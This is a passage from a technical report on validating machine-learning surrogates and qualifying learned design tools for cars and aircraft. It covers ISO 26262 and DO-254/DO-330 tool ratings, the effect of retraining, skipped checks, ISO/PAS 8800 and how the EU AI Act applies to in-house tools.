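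### Simulating the finalists

Running the full simulation on the design with the lowest predicted drag removes the surrogate's optimistic error, because the simulation doesn't depend on the surrogate. Simulating several finalists is better, because that design is often not the best. With Volkswagen's figures, simulating the top ten of 100 designs takes 200 hours on 960 cores, compared with 2,000 hours for all 100.

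The team doesn't check the designs it rejects, so it can miss a good shape whose drag the surrogate overestimates. It can estimate how often this happens by simulating a few rejected designs chosen at random. The team can't judge the surrogate's overall accuracy from the finalists, because selecting for low predicted drag favors designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates.

The new simulations can then join the training data. They are especially useful because they include shapes whose performance the surrogate overestimated, so the next search can no longer exploit the same errors. Flexcompute (2026), a simulation company, sells a product that runs candidates through its full solver and adds the results to the training data. It claims high accuracy from as few as 10 to 20 simulations. Nerrise and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since Transolver's pressure errors were still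 between 0.097 and 0.255 with ten simulations. The team should keep the older simulations in the training set so that the surrogate doesn't lose accuracy on other cars.

A surrogate trained on CFD inherits the simulation's errors, and CFD alone can't reveal them. If the simulation puts the separation point in the wrong place on every estateback, the surrogate will learn to do the same, and rerunning the finalists in CFD will give the same wrong answer. A wind tunnel test can expose the error because it measures real airflow. Volkswagen's simulation method had been validated against wind tunnel measurements before Jacob and colleagues used it, and IBM and Dallara plan to add tunnel and track measurements to their training data. Tunnel tests are too expensive to run on hundreds of variants, so they are most useful for the few designs where a simulation error would change the decision.

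An undetected drag error reduces range or increases fuel use, but other surrogates affect safety more directly. In a second article, GM (2026) says that machine learning and simulation have cut the time it needs to analyze how a roof crushes from between 8 and 40 hours to less than five minutes. It adds that physical testing "remains essential".

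## Tool qualification rules for cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft makers had to decide how far to trust their design tools long before those tools used machine learning. A bug in a compiler or synthesis program can put a fault into a brake controller, so the safety standards of both industries include a method for rating tools. The rating depends on what a tool's errors could do and what would detect them, so a team can also apply the method to a learned model.

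### Impact, detection and confidence level

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. Under part 8, clause 11, the development team rates each software tool in two ways. Tool impact (TI) is about whether a malfunction could introduce a fault that violates a safety requirement, or let such a fault go unnoticed. Tool error detection (TD) is the team's confidence that something else in the process would prevent or catch the malfunction. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

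| Tool impact | Error detection | Level | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | Any | TCL1 | Nothing further |
| TI2: possible effect | TD1: high confidence | TCL1 | Nothing further |
| TI2 | TD2: medium confidence | TCL2 | Qualify the tool |
| TI2 | TD3: all other cases | TCL3 | Qualify the tool with the most rigour |

The least favourable ratings are the default. Under the definitions in Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, a team may choose TI1 only if it can argue that no harmful effect is possible. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* reports that chip design tools, including those for synthesis, simulation and placement, typically receive TI2, so the tool confidence level usually depends on how likely errors are to be detected.

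TCL1 means that the team needs no further evidence about a tool when using it in a particular way. The name "confidence level" is misleading because it suggests that the tool is especially good. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that all three ratings depend on how a project uses the tool. Siemens therefore objects to claims that a tool has "achieved" a level, but its competitors use similar language. Synopsys' *Understanding ISO 26262 for Semiconductors* says chip designers need tools certified in the TCL1 category, and I-Connect007 reports that Cadence's documentation for its circuit board tools earned a "Fit for Purpose - TCL1" certificate. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1*, a team may use TCL2 and TCL3 tools if it qualifies them.

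A team can qualify a tool in four ways: by collecting evidence from past use, evaluating the tool's development process, validating the tool by testing it against its requirements, or showing that its developers followed a safety standard. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification*, how strongly the automotive standard recommends each method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the function being developed. ASILs range from A to D, with D the strictest. Siemens validates its own tools, partly because the standard highly recommends validation for the strictest levels.

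Companies must rate the tools they develop for themselves as well as those they buy. An in-house model used in developing a brake controller therefore needs a rating, even if only six engineers use it. But the rating covers only safety. A placement tool that makes a chip 9% slower, as in the BlackParrot example, violates no safety requirement, so ISO 26262 gives the team no reason to look for the slowdown.

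### Checking the output or qualifying the tool

Aviation has separate standards for airborne electronic hardware (DO-254) and software (DO-178C). Verification Academy's *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254* explains that under DO-254 a team must assess every tool, which means examining its role in the design process. The team need not qualify every tool, that is, demonstrate that each one produces the expected outputs.

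A team can often avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output. DO-254 calls this independent assessment, and Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs* quotes the standard's definition, a method that "verifies the correctness of the tool output using an independent means." Teams commonly do this with synthesis and place and route tools by checking their output and testing the finished device. They can also cite relevant history, meaning a record of good results in earlier use.

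If neither applies, the next step depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Verification tools at levels A and B and design tools at level C need a basic qualification. Design tools at levels A and B need a much more demanding one, because they can introduce errors directly into the hardware.

A third document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. It was written alongside the software standard, but Rapita Systems notes that it can also apply to hardware development tools. The trigger is similar to DO-254's. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The amount of work depends on the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the strictest. MathWorks gives the levels:

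| Role of the tool | Software level A | Software level B | Software level C | Software level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output becomes part of the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and the team uses it to cut other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row is important for machine learning, since companies often adopt a learned tool in order to run fewer slow checks.

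*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, lists what DO-330 would require of that program. Its developers would have to document its intended behaviour and the limits of what it covers, plan its verification, and set up a process for reporting and resolving anomalies. They would also have to ensure that engineers on certified projects use only the qualified version.

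The tools used to build a tool may also need qualification. FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, says they do for TQL-1 to TQL-4 if nobody verifies their output. For a learned model, these tools would include the training software and perhaps the simulator that produced the labels.

### Four learned tools under the rules

The table rates tools from earlier sections by both methods. The ratings follow from the definitions, but an assessor could disagree with some of them.

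| Tool and use | What would catch an error | ISO 26262 | DO-254 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot predictor, followed by simulation of the whole layout | The simulation | TI2, TD1: TCL1 | No qualification |
| Hotspot predictor in place of simulation | Production tests, in part | TI2, TD2 or TD3: TCL2 or TCL3 | Basic qualification at levels A and B |
| Circuit generator, followed by an equivalence proof | The proof | TI2, TD1: TCL1 | No qualification |
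| Test selector, with every test run before release | The full run | TI2, TD1: TCL1 | No qualification |
| Test selector, with skipped tests never run | Nothing reliable | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | Basic qualification at levels A and B |

Both rows describe the same hotspot predictor. In the example with a million clips, it missed five of the 100 true hotspots. If the team simulates the whole layout anyway, the simulator finds those five, but if the predictor replaces the simulator, all five go to the factory. Production tests will catch a wire printed with a gap, but a wire that is too thin may pass the tests and break after several years in a car. A team that simulates only the flagged clips has nearly the same problem, because nothing checks the clips that the predictor wrongly passed.

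The circuit generator may be the least reliable of these tools, but it reasonably gets the easiest rating because a complete proof rejects every faulty circuit. The result then depends on the equivalence checker, which needs its own rating. If the checker wrongly reports that two circuits match, simulation of the finished netlist might find the difference, but a team that isn't confident of this has to qualify the checker. Relying on the checker is still better than relying on the generator, because the checker has an exact specification and doesn't change each time the company collects new training data. The generator's rating also assumes that a correct reference circuit is available. Without one, the generator's errors could go undetected, and its rating would be TCL2 or TCL3.

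The deciding factor for the test selector is whether every test runs on the version that the company releases. Running the skipped tests on a random sample of changes is not enough, because a 2% sample catches only about 2% of the missed faults. On aircraft software, the selector would probably fall in the middle row of the DO-330 table, because the team uses its output to justify skipping other tests.

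If an agent writes both a circuit and its tests, the tests are a doubtful basis for a TD1 rating. DO-254 requires independent means of checking, and an agent that misreads a requirement may make the same mistake in the circuit and the tests.

A tool malfunctions when it departs from its specification, but a predictor can also make errors while meeting its specification, which is rarely a problem with conventional tools. If the specification says that a predictor finds at least 95% of hotspots, it can miss five in every 100 and still pass validation, and the missed hotspots would reach the factory. The team would have to treat those misses as expected faults in the chip and protect against them in some other way. ISO 26262 offers little help, since it grades detection only as high, medium or other and gives no acceptable miss rate.

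### When retraining changes the tool

Both industries tie their evidence to a particular version of a tool. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a team reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the qualification level, supporting data, operating environment, tool requirements and version all stay the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the impact to determine how much of the earlier evidence still holds, then requalify the tool. ISO 26262 works similarly in practice. Siemens rejects the claim in some qualification reports that a certificate also covers future versions, and says that changes require at least a new review of the reasons behind the qualification.

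*ESBMC* reports that rapid development conflicts sharply with this discipline, because each release that changes what the program can do may need requalification. Learned tools can change much faster. T-Technologies retrains its test selector every two weeks, and GRAPE, the virtual metrology model, updates itself after every wafer.

Impact analysis is also less useful for a learned tool. When a programmer corrects one function in a conventional tool, the team can often show that the rest of the code is unchanged and keep most of its evidence. Retraining a neural network usually changes every weight a little, so any part of its behaviour may have changed, and the team has to repeat the whole validation.

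An automated test could make this practical. To show with 95% confidence that a hotspot predictor misses fewer than 1% of hotspots, the team must test it on about 300 known hotspots and find no misses. Once the team has those hotspots, the test takes little time to run. But if the developers keep choosing the version that does best on the same 300 hotspots, they fit the model to the test, and the result stops being evidence about new layouts. A team could freeze one version for the length of a project and keep some of its hotspots hidden from the developers. It would also need to archive that version. Siemens advises customers to check that a vendor keeps its qualification evidence for 20 years after release. For a learned model, that would mean keeping the weights, the training data and software that can still run the model.

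### Errors that depend on the design

Conventional tools also fail on some inputs, but their developers can usually describe the limits, for example by listing the language features that a compiler doesn't support. A learned model's limits are harder to write down. The developers of a congestion predictor could limit its declared use to 28 nm designs. Hu and colleagues' results would support that limit, since their model lost more than half of its rank correlation on a different node. But the predictor may also fail on a 28 nm graphics chip, and nobody can be sure until the router has run.

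To rely on an earlier qualification under DO-330, the team must show that the new operating environment matches the old one. For a compiler, the environment is roughly the computer and the settings, and a new program is just another input. But a new chip design can change a learned model's error rate as much as a new version of the tool would. A cautious team would therefore treat each new kind of chip as a new environment and check the model's accuracy on it before relying on the old qualification.

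The same problem weakens evidence from past use, which both ISO 26262 and DO-254 accept in some form. If a model has worked on 20 chips without a known failure, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure on the next chip is about 14%, even if that chip is drawn from the same pool. If it comes from a different pool, the bound doesn't apply. Past use also counts as evidence only if somebody was checking for failures at the time, because a team that never simulated the unflagged clips had no way to notice a missed hotspot.

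### When engineers stop checking

A TD1 rating assumes that engineers will carry out the check. If a check catches 99% of a tool's errors but a team behind schedule skips it on one block in ten, the share of errors that get through rises from 1% to about 11%, while the documented rating remains TD1.

An engineer who co-wrote Siemens's guide recalls that, when he worked in quality control, the main cause of product defects was people not following the process. He uses this to argue for testing a tool directly instead of auditing how its developers built it. People can equally fail to follow the process for the checks that come after the tool. Siemens accepts that checks built into a design flow can reasonably justify TCL1, but adds that even a slight difference between the certified flow and the customer's own will void the certification. An engineer who skips a simulation under deadline pressure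 creates such a difference, and it may not be recorded.

A more accurate model can make the problem worse. If one in a thousand of a generator's circuits fails the equivalence proof, an engineer may run the proof for a year without seeing a failure, and skipping it then seems harmless. A tool that raises many false alarms creates the opposite problem. In the hotspot example, more than 99% of the flags were wrong, and a reviewer who had dismissed 200 of them would probably look less carefully at the next one. A check that depends on someone reading such a list hardly deserves a high-confidence rating.

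Software can enforce some checks. For example, a release program can reject any netlist that lacks a completed proof for that exact file, so that skipping the proof requires a deliberate and visible decision. For human reviews, a team can occasionally plant a known error and record whether the reviewer finds it. The results would support a TD rating better than a written procedure would. When a company removes an approval step because its agents have done well, as Synopsys expects customers to do, it should rate the tool again, because the earlier rating relied partly on that step to detect errors.

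### What standards bodies and vendors say about AI in tools

The car industry's newest safety document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), covers AI systems installed in road vehicles but, according to its scope, "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods." It therefore covers a neural network that recognises pedestrians if it runs in the car, but not one that helped to lay out the car's chip.

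Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build AI models. Validas, which sells tool qualification services, says in a piece also titled *ISO/PAS 8800* that the principles of ISO 26262 part 8, clause 11 apply directly to these tools, which include data annotation tools and machine learning frameworks. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a subclause on retraining, revalidating and reapproving AI, but it concerns systems already in use in vehicles. An in-house team could borrow the procedure, since it covers the same sequence of steps that a retrained design tool needs. ISO/PAS 8800 is already due for revision.

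Guidance from aviation authorities also mainly covers AI in aviation applications. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) draws on a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works together with them. The 2025 paper cites a separate research paper on qualifying the tools used to develop such systems. Official guidance specific to machine learning tools for chip design is hard to find.

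Companies have also begun to use AI to prepare safety evidence. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes that language models draft the tables that list how each part of a chip can fail and what would detect the failure. It warns that the drafts may contain plausible but false entries, and that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL do not yet have formal criteria for accepting such evidence. Experts would have to review every entry. Design tools have the same problem, but an error here could hide a weakness in the safety case as well as in the chip.

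Vendors say their AI tools can go through the ordinary qualification process. *Achieving automotive functional safety compliance* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes the ISO 26262 certification of Siemens's Solido software, which uses machine learning to reach the accuracy of a detailed circuit simulator with a fraction of the simulations. Siemens EDA says that the assessment body TÜV Saar has audited and certified each tool in Questa One, its verification line, which includes AI features. *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports that Synopsys became the first company to have a product certified under ISO/PAS 8800 in May 2026. That certificate covers a product that goes into vehicles, so it isn't evidence about Synopsys's design tools.

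These certificates show that a tool containing machine learning can satisfy an assessor, not that its predictions will be accurate on a particular customer's chip. Synopsys itself cautions that certification is no guarantee. A customer that retrains a certified tool on its own designs should assume it now has a different version, to which the vendor's evidence may no longer apply. Synopsys needed about 100 people and almost a year to certify its own tools. Few companies could put that many people on qualifying an in-house model, so most will find it cheaper to keep an independent check on the model's output and aim for TCL1.

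### Own use under the EU AI Act

ISO 26262 and the aviation documents are standards, which bind a company through its contracts and product approval. The EU AI Act is a law, and it may apply to a tool that the company never sells, because *Article 3* defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose."

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers systems used only inside the company that built them, but finds several readings of the text under which it does. It also examines the exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, which is narrow and does not extend to product-oriented work. A company could therefore hardly rely on it for a model that helps design its next chip. Testing the model before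 anyone uses it in real work does not by itself make the Act apply.

Even if the Act covers a design tool, the tool is unlikely to be high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties. Under the product safety rules, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if a third party must assess that product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the product. A hotspot predictor runs on the chip company's computers and never becomes part of the car, so it would not be a safety component even if its mistake caused a brake controller to fail.

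This result may seem strange because the draft guidelines otherwise take a broad view of danger. They treat a program that optimises combustion in a gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its only purpose is to save energy. But that program operates inside the appliance, whereas for a design tool the law relies on the rules for the finished product to catch the error. Cars and aircraft are also among the listed products for which only a few articles of the Act apply directly.

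The other list of high-risk systems covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the management of workers, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Circuit design isn't on the list, but an engineering assistant could come close to managing workers. NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, for example, recommended who should deal with each bug. If a company used such a system to assign work based on engineers' past behaviour, or to rate their performance, the system might be high-risk because of how it manages workers, regardless of the chip being designed.

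These conclusions are provisional. The European Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still refers to the guidelines as a draft in September, and says the Act's line between AI and conventional optimisation software is unclear. The European Union has since amended the definition of a safety component to include only systems that could harm people or property, so design tools are even less likely to count. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

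A company should reassess whether a model is high-risk if it moves the model from the design office into a product. For example, a network that predicts how hot a chip will get is probably not high-risk when engineers use it to compare layouts. If they later install the same network in a car to slow the processor before it overheats, it becomes part of the product, and its failure could affect the driver. A model that controls factory equipment is also more likely to be high-risk than a design tool, because it may be part of a regulated machine. A polishing model that removes too much material causes only financial loss, which the draft guidelines do not count as danger, but a model that decides when to shut off a toxic gas would be a safety component.
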